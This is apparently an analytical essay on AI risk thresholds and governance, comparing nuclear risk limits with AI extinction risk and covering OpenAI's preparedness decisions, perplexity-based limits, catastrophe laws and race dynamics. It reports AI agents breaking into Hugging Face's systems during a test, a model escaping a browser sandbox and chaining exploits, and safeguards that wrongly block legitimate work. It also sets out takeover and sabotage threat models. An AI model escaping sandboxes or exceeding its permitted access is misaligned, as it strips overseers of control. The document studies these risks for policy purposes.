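Nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on risk. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. It later applied the same approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001):

| Yearly risk of death for one person | How the regulator treats it |
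|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers should ordinarily face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that an industry should impose on a member of the public |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Low enough that the regulator will not usually ask for further reductions |

A risk between the upper limit and one in a million is acceptable only once operators have reduced it to the point where the next safety measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

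The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. One goal is that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 1 in 2,000, so the limit on added risk was about 1 in 2 million a year.

If AI creates a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year, everyone has a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of dying from it. That is ten times the British limit for the public and about 2,000 times the American goal. The chance of extinction would have to be below 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent a century, to meet the British limit. Scher and colleagues attribute the 10 per cent figure to many experts. Spread over ten years, that is about 1 per cent a year, or 100 times the British limit.

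This comparison supports halt advocates' appeal to consistency, but it leaves out two important things. First, a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people die together. The British regulator has a separate guideline for accidents that kill 50 people or more, which it treats as intolerable if their estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8.2 billion people would be about 1 in 820 billion a year. The regulator never intended this use of the guideline, and no one could show that an AI system met such a limit.

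The second omission is the technology's benefit. Nuclear power provides electricity, which people can also get from other sources, whereas advanced AI might prevent a large share of all deaths. If it halved the present death rate of 0.76 per cent a year, each person's risk would fall by 0.38 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.1 points that AI added. In Jones's model, that trade would be worthwhile. An industrial safety regulator, however, would not usually let a company justify the risk of killing some people by the chance of curing others.

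### Were the limits derived or chosen?

The British regulator based its figure of 1 in 1,000 on the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as mining, not on a fault tree. It took that risk as roughly the most that people put up with. For the public it divided the figure by ten, which brought the limit close to the average Briton's yearly risk of dying on the road at the time. In the United States, the Commission used 0.1 per cent to quantify "no significant additional risk". Another commission could have chosen 1 per cent without making any factual error about reactors.

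The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to find such limits in people's behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as those that others impose on them. If the British regulator had treated work as voluntary and used Starr's ratio, its limit for the public would have been 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000.

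Starr's method also assumes that people find acceptable whatever risks they have lived with. Miners may have taken dangerous jobs because the alternative was poverty. A death rate in mining is a fact about the past, and using it to set a limit for anyone else requires a value judgement.

Officials published their reasons for these limits, compared the figures with familiar dangers, and answered to elected governments that could overrule them, so the limits were still far from arbitrary. A fault tree could then show whether a particular reactor met the limit.

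### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own thresholds to GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased model. A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find previously unknown security flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help.
2. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

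On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The wording favoured caution, since OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the level.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not involve Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run ten days later.

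On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model on 3 September. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced requests such as writing a demonstration attack, while a small group of testers got fuller access.

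The framework had settled some of this in advance, but much less than the word "threshold" suggests:

| Question | Fixed in April 2025 | Decided in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model Critical? | Either of the two conditions above | Whether the test results met them |
| What must OpenAI do? | Halt further development until it has specified standards for safeguards at the Critical level | What those standards should be, and which work could continue |
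| When is release acceptable? | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether Astra's safeguards did so |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and with oversight by a board committee | No change |

Even the capability finding required judgement. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but it is debatable whether they count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

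The promised response was even looser. OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified standards, but it set no minimum length for the halt and no test for the standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, had already noted that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls that it was still extending. Whether that counts as the promised halt depends on when those controls became the Critical standard.

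Whether a model can be released depends mostly on what "sufficiently minimize" means. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether Astra was safe enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year seriously try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and that each group the safeguards fail to stop has a 1 per cent chance of success. The safeguards must stop 90 per cent of the groups to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below about 2 per cent, and 99.95 per cent to keep it below 0.01 per cent. The same safeguards could therefore pass or fail depending on what yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable, which the framework does not specify.

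In addition to using refusals, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can interrupt suspicious work. But stricter safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including some unrelated to hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The earlier rules were more definite about release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. But it also made the Critical level harder to reach, and the first condition for that level required working attacks "across all software projects". The 2025 revision made Critical easier to reach and replaced the fixed limit on release with a judgement about what is sufficient.

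The standard version of Astra might have passed the 2023 test, since it refuses the most dangerous work. It would have been much harder for GPT-6 Cyber to pass. OpenAI built that model to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a few vetted customers on 5 November. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For GPT-6 Cyber to pass, OpenAI would have had to argue that careful vetting of customers reduced the risk to medium.

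*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examined what the framework obliges the company to do and reached the conclusion in its title a year before Astra's release. Its claim is about guarantees, so the safeguards that OpenAI did introduce do not refute it. OpenAI delayed Astra, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the company's leaders could have judged weaker safeguards sufficient without breaking the written rules.

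The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. This makes some sense, because strict safeguards on one model achieve less once attackers can use another. But the acceptable level of risk then depends partly on what competitors do.

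### A common limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they develop AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Evaluators give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

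On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

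Developers can use the measure for many generations of models, whereas a new model may soon get full marks on a test of mathematics or coding. The measure also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR supports it and calls it a natural metric for limits of this kind. Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test data.

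Most companies could not make that comparison, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that perplexity does not reflect the gains from teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as about equally dangerous. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

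A perplexity limit is one step further removed from risk than a capability threshold. Deriving one would require knowing which capabilities appear at each score and how much harm they would cause. Pachocki writes that even for past models, researchers could not have known in advance which capabilities would appear. His proposal is better understood as a reasonable precaution against capabilities nobody has yet identified, but that does not determine what the limit should be.

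The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not specify an initial limit or a starting date. OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76, so a limit of 0.75 would stop it almost at once, while a limit of 0.68 would let it pass through the range that Pachocki expects to be transformative. A company further behind, at 0.819, might prefer the stricter limit because it could catch up while OpenAI waited. Companies could therefore agree on every point in OpenAI's graph and still disagree about where to set the limit.

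### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Legislatures have begun to settle part of the question by defining catastrophe in law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at "mass casualties" or $500 million in damage. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed in September 2025, covers the risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

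These definitions differ greatly from the ones used by OpenAI and by Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed experts about AI risks. The last column divides the money by the number of people, taking OpenAI's "thousands" as 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion:

| Definition | Harm to people | Financial loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
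| New York's first version | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, and the two state laws imply fairly similar values. The values implied by the OpenAI definition and the Saeri and colleagues definition differ by a factor of about 1,000, although neither group meant to put a price on a life.

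The number of victims matters more in practice. If an AI-assisted attack killed 60 people, California would count it as a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI writes that it also guards against many lesser harms and set a high threshold to focus attention on the worst ones. A state that has to answer to the families of 60 victims may have good reason to set a lower threshold. None of the legal definitions would cover the comfortable but permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki fear.

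California's law also sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be. It applies to risks that are "foreseeable and material", and requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The legislature decided what counts as a catastrophe and mostly left the companies to decide how much risk of one to accept. The first version of New York's law would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide what was reasonable.

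### Should developers set the limit?

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in the safety of critical systems such as nuclear plants, thinks this leaves the most important decision to the wrong people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that a risk threshold reflects how much harm a society is willing to bear. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, so that decision should be made through democratic deliberation.

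Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over this decision. In their view, talk of an arms race and speculative existential threats has helped justify weaker standards for AI, especially in military use, than established fields would allow. In the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *Computer Says Kill*, Khlaaf also criticises the industry for redefining safety and relying on benchmarks that prove little about it. Advocates of a halt also distrust the companies, but many of them consider extinction the main danger and would have to persuade the public of that too.

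Developers have a reasonable case for setting limits themselves. They see new capabilities first and may need to act within days, which is faster than any legislature works. OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra the night before publishing it, after a few days of evaluations. Company rules are also easier to revise when a test turns out to be misleading. OpenAI described its first thresholds in 2023 as speculative, and a law that fixed them then might not have required anyone to act until there were working attacks on all software. And where governments have not set limits, a company that waited for them to do so would have none in the meantime.

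All of this supports having developers run the tests and respond quickly, but it is much weaker support for letting them choose how much risk the public must bear. British nuclear regulation separates those jobs. The operator writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that its plant is safe enough, and the regulator judges it against limits the operator did not choose. OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, but its own leaders set the standard and decide whether it has been met. Those leaders may be conscientious, but their company earns money from a release, while most of the people exposed to the danger do not.

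In nuclear safety, the operator must show that the risk is low enough before it gets permission to run the plant. A public limit on risk could be applied to general-purpose AI in the same way, even if nobody can calculate the risk of such a system as safety engineers can for a reactor. Applying the rule to AI would mean treating ignorance of a system's risk as a reason not to release it. This is a strict position that might keep useful systems off the market for years, which is a good reason for people other than the developers and their engineers to have a say in it.

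Democratic control is harder to achieve over the risk of human extinction than over the risk from a nuclear reactor. People in Britain could take their objections to the Sizewell reactor to their own Parliament. If an American company creates a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction, a person in Kenya bears the same risk as a person in California but has no vote in American elections, and may have a different view of how much risk the benefits are worth.

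## Does one danger point to one policy?

Even if every country agreed on how much extinction risk to accept, they would still have to agree on how to stay within that limit. They could stop developing more capable AI, threaten anyone who pushed ahead, or rely on a careful developer to reach superintelligence first. People who fear losing control of AI have recommended each of these policies.

### Three remedies for loss of control

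In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the danger in terms that most advocates of a halt would accept. They worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A company with an AI that could do world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. Nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed.

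MIRI proposes an international halt in response to this danger. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could use spies and insiders to corrupt the training data, then hack the data centre's cooling systems and, if those failed, attack the building with missiles. Because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt, and superintelligence would arrive later.

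Deterrence can work without a treaty, but only if rivals can see what the others are building and disable it, and everyone believes that they would. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect its project. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

Critics doubt that these conditions would last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage its development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence fails if one important decision-maker hasn't understood the threat. They expect better chips and algorithms to make any such regime temporary. They also argue that threats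 of sabotage could escalate into war, though they accept that an unrestrained race carries that risk too.

Deterrence, the remedy Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is also unlikely to meet their own standard for acceptable risk. They report that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and they want governments to accept about as little risk from AI. They could fairly reply that no other policy would meet the standard either, but then the standard gives no reason to choose deterrence over a halt.

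The third remedy is for a careful developer to win the race. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, many people at the leading companies believe that only a well-aligned superintelligence built before any other can prevent catastrophe. This works only if the extra safety work fits within the company's lead. A six-month lead leaves room for four months of it but not two years. The company must then use its superintelligence to stop less careful rivals from building a dangerous one, without seizing power for itself. Its rivals must also hold back while it does this, and Hendrycks and colleagues think China would not.

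An appendix to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the assumptions that would change MIRI's plans if they proved wrong. One is about AI, that alignment is difficult, but others are about whether enough countries could agree to a long halt and enforce it. Someone could share MIRI's values and accept its whole account of how AI might kill everyone, yet still prefer deterrence because they expect governments to cheat on treaties.

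### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, start from the same danger and reach a much stranger conclusion. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. With chalk she would climb higher before falling, so a friend who knew she would fall should refuse to give her any. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk:

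1. AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure is an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it happens.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.
5. So we should not adopt the safety measures.

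The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Cappelen and colleagues give three arguments for the first premise, which many people would reject. First, safety always depends on fallible people and devices. Second, safety requires precision and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Third, even if AI improves defences as fast as it increases the danger, chance fluctuations will eventually make the danger exceed the defences.

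The argument is weaker in its focus on the first failure. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet will probably stop climbing, but AI companies might carry on after an accident. Suppose that without safety measures, AI kills 20,000 people in five years. With them, there is no accident for 15 years, and then AI kills 20 million. Refusing the safety measures looks much better only if the early accident prevents the later disaster.

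Let *q* be the chance that the early accident prevents the disaster, and *r* the chance that safety measures do. The expected number of deaths is 20,000 + (1 − *q*) × 20 million without safety measures, and (1 − *r*) × 20 million with them. Safety measures therefore save lives on average if *r* is greater than *q* − 0.001. In practice, they only have to be about as likely as the accident to prevent the disaster. The argument looks compelling in the story of the climber because *r* is 0 and *q* is 1 there.

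Cappelen and colleagues' reasons for a low *r* are also reasons for a low *q*. If people are too fallible to make AI safe, an accident is unlikely to make them less fallible, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that institutions would learn quickly enough. An accident would then help mainly by convincing people to stop. But if governments can stop AI development, they should do so before the accident and save the 20,000 lives as well.

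Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them on the way down. Similarly, a well-protected power grid is harder to attack and quicker to repair. They also leave open what governments should do if the argument succeeds. Possibilities they suggest include banning some AI research and restricting hardware, which MIRI would welcome, as well as moving away from certain kinds of safety work.

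### When the remedies conflict

Governments also face several dangers at once, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this is true of the two dangers people worry about most. Guarding against a superintelligence means putting AI under central control. But if AI is an ordinary technology, the greater danger is that people will use it to dominate or exploit others, and central control gives a few of them more power to do so. Open access spreads that power more widely, but it could let somebody release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between central control and open access is unlikely to work.

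An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose the only possible catastrophes are an AI takeover and a lasting human tyranny, and that they cannot both happen:

| | Central control | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of lasting tyranny | 8% | 3% |
| Total if both are equally bad | 10 | 9 |
| Total if tyranny is half as bad | 6 | 7.5 |

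Two people who accept every probability in the table can still disagree about policy. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as a takeover should favour open access, while someone who thinks it is half as bad, perhaps because its victims might one day overthrow it, should favour central control. The two policies have equal totals when tyranny is 80 per cent as bad as a takeover.

Better research could still make the choice easier. If it showed that the chance of takeover under open access was 8 per cent instead of 6, the total for open access would rise to 11 when both outcomes are equally bad, and both people would favour central control.

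The weights matter only when each policy is better on one danger and worse on another. MIRI doesn't think that is the position we are in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates its four trajectories on four dangers, where "lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a global dictatorship:

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
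| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

No other trajectory is rated safer than a halt on any of the four dangers, so anyone who accepted these ratings would judge a halt safest, however they weighted the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably rate the risk of lock-in under a halt above "medium". The ratings also leave out the delay in benefits that a halt would cause, which MIRI lists separately as a drawback.

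### Nonproliferation or resilience?

The same conflict appears in the choice between nonproliferation and resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation for the most dangerous systems. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track uranium, companies to protect model weights from theft, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to limit who can build them. They also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own staff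 will have the access that some safety research requires.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Hendrycks and colleagues think societies should spread technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and restrict potentially catastrophic ones that help attackers more. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably accept that rule, but they believe AI mostly helps defenders in cybersecurity, because organisations can use it to find and fix their own weaknesses first. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that browsers such as Chrome are repaired quickly, but the software running critical infrastructure often goes years without repairs. Both could be right about different systems, so the same rule might favour openness for some AI tools and restriction for others.

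They also disagree about how to prevent biological attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have such an advantage over defenders that governments must also restrict AI systems capable of helping to make biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They call three of them "no regret" because they should help whatever AI turns out to be:

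- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building up the expertise and information that good policy needs, for instance by funding research and requiring developers to be transparent;
- preparing direct defences, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth group includes releasing model weights openly and encouraging competition between developers. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously while staying ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open weights because, unlike a subsidy or a law, they can't be withdrawn once people have copied them.

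### When is pausing a state's best response?

Whether a halt is possible depends partly on what each state would gain by ignoring it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, uses game theory to show that racing is not necessarily always in a state's interest, although critics often say that it is, whatever the state's rivals do.

In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that pauses has none. Racing also makes a state faster, because it skips safety work. The best response depends on four other inputs:

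- *C* is the cost of losing control, which both states suffer, measured against the value of winning safely. If *C* is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. If it is 1, the loser gets nothing, and if it is 0, the loser does as well as the winner.
- Δ is the leading state's lead in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a given lead or a burst of speed does less to decide who wins.

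Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). The model's formulas then give these chances for the first state:

| First state | Second state | First state wins the race | Someone loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 82% | 12% |
| Pauses | Races | 18% | 12% |
| Races | Races | 50% | 15% |

If its rival pauses, the first state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent by racing, but racing creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing is the better choice if *C* is above about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. The first state should then pause only if *C* is above about 8.9.

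Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds" that can result:

- In Preemption, both states race. With two level states, this happens if *C* is below 1.6.
- In Trust, each state would pause if it knew that the other would, but would race if it expected the other to. This happens if *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause. This happens if *C* is above 8.9.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. This requires a gap between them. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, it happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

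The thresholds move considerably when the inputs change. These figures, again for two level states, come from the same formulas:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| As above | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
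| Racing has a 30% risk instead of 15% | *C* above 0.6 | *C* above 21.3 |

In the last row, doubling the danger surprisingly makes a state much less willing to pause alone, because the model turns all skipped safety work into speed. A rival that takes twice the risk becomes so fast that a pausing state almost never wins, so pausing prevents very few disasters. If the risk doubled without making the rival faster, the threshold would be about 3.1 instead of 21.3. How a more alarming threat model affects the case for pausing alone therefore depends on why racing is dangerous.

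A threat model could supply only some of the inputs. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, but *C* depends on how a leader weighs a catastrophe against the value of national supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A leader who took it literally would set *C* at or below zero and race against an equal rival even if that rival had paused. Another leader could accept the same 15 per cent, set *C* at 5 and agree to a pause that the rival also kept. A leader who set *C* as high as 10 should pause without waiting for the rival.

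In the Trust world, a state most needs a reason to believe its rival. Inspections could provide one. The threat of sabotage might help too, because a state gains nothing from racing if its rival can reliably cancel out the extra speed. Some supporters of deterrence and some supporters of a treaty may therefore be trying to solve the same problem.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters by scientists and the creation of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This shows that people are worried about AI, but not that any government considers losing control several times as bad as losing the race. The model also treats each state as a single actor that chooses once between racing and pausing. A real government can change its policy every year,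 and may care more about the next election than about either outcome.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People with different threat models can also support the same policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI almost entirely, but accepts that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could still hold without it.

A larger test came in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass humans. They and Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly have disagreed more about the future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", because Kokotajlo's side expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. But the five of them worked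 with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini on a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on the following measures:

- Researchers should work on alignment, which nobody has solved, and also on ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment fails.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
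- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it.
- The law should give whistleblowers stronger protection and make it safe for outside researchers to test models.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement of AI in secret, which all the authors consider dangerous.

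They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it.

The two sides want much of this for different reasons, so they can support the same law without settling their disagreement. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want disclosure because it could reveal that AI has begun to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they want better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails.

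In the invented example of central control and open access, suppose better auditing cut all four risks in the table by a quarter. The totals would fall from 10 and 9 to 7.5 and 6.75 for the person who thinks tyranny is as bad as a takeover, and from 6 and 7.5 to 4.5 and about 5.6 for the person who thinks it is half as bad. Both should want the auditing, but they would still disagree about open access.

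The joint statement has similar limits. It does not recommend a pause, licensing or limits on who may obtain powerful AI, and it takes no position on releasing model weights. It also records a disagreement over whether controls other than alignment will help to manage AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, while Kokotajlo's side expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

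The two sides in the Asterisk statement could agree partly because they were mostly discussing the next few years. Both expected AI to remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if such systems arrived within a decade. At the time, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. If an auditor reported tomorrow that a company had fully automated its AI research, the statement would have helped bring this to light, but it would give a government no guidance on whether to stop the company.

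According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights. This partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about concentrated power, because no single project would control the technology. But governments would still have to hold developers back for years because of a forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

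## When may a government restrict AI on a disputed forecast?

Governments might have no right to impose a slowdown until 2040 even if inspectors could verify it, no country would cheat, and the risk of catastrophe would fall. A city could probably reduce burglary by making every resident wear a tracking device, but that would not give the mayor the authority to order it.

### The argument from public justification

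Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments lack this authority over AI development. They rely on public justification, the principle that state coercion must rest on reasons that reasonable citizens could accept. For example, a government that banned Sunday work because God forbids it would be giving atheists a reason they could not accept. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

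1. A government may limit people's freedom only for reasons that reasonable citizens could accept.
2. The case for restricting AI development relies on forecasts that a catastrophe is fairly likely.
3. Reasonable people can reject those forecasts.
4. So a government may not restrict AI development because of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to private or academic forecasting. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby need not explain them, because listeners can ignore them, but a government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people who have to obey the resulting law. The explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall on some people more than others, as a ban on the open release of AI models would.

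Much of the essay defends the third step. An asteroid forecast would pass the test because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. AI forecasters have no similar record of smaller events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median participant with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

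We also cannot tell whom to believe from forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, we would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. A forecaster could therefore do very well on elections and still overestimate the chance of extinction by a factor of ten thousand.

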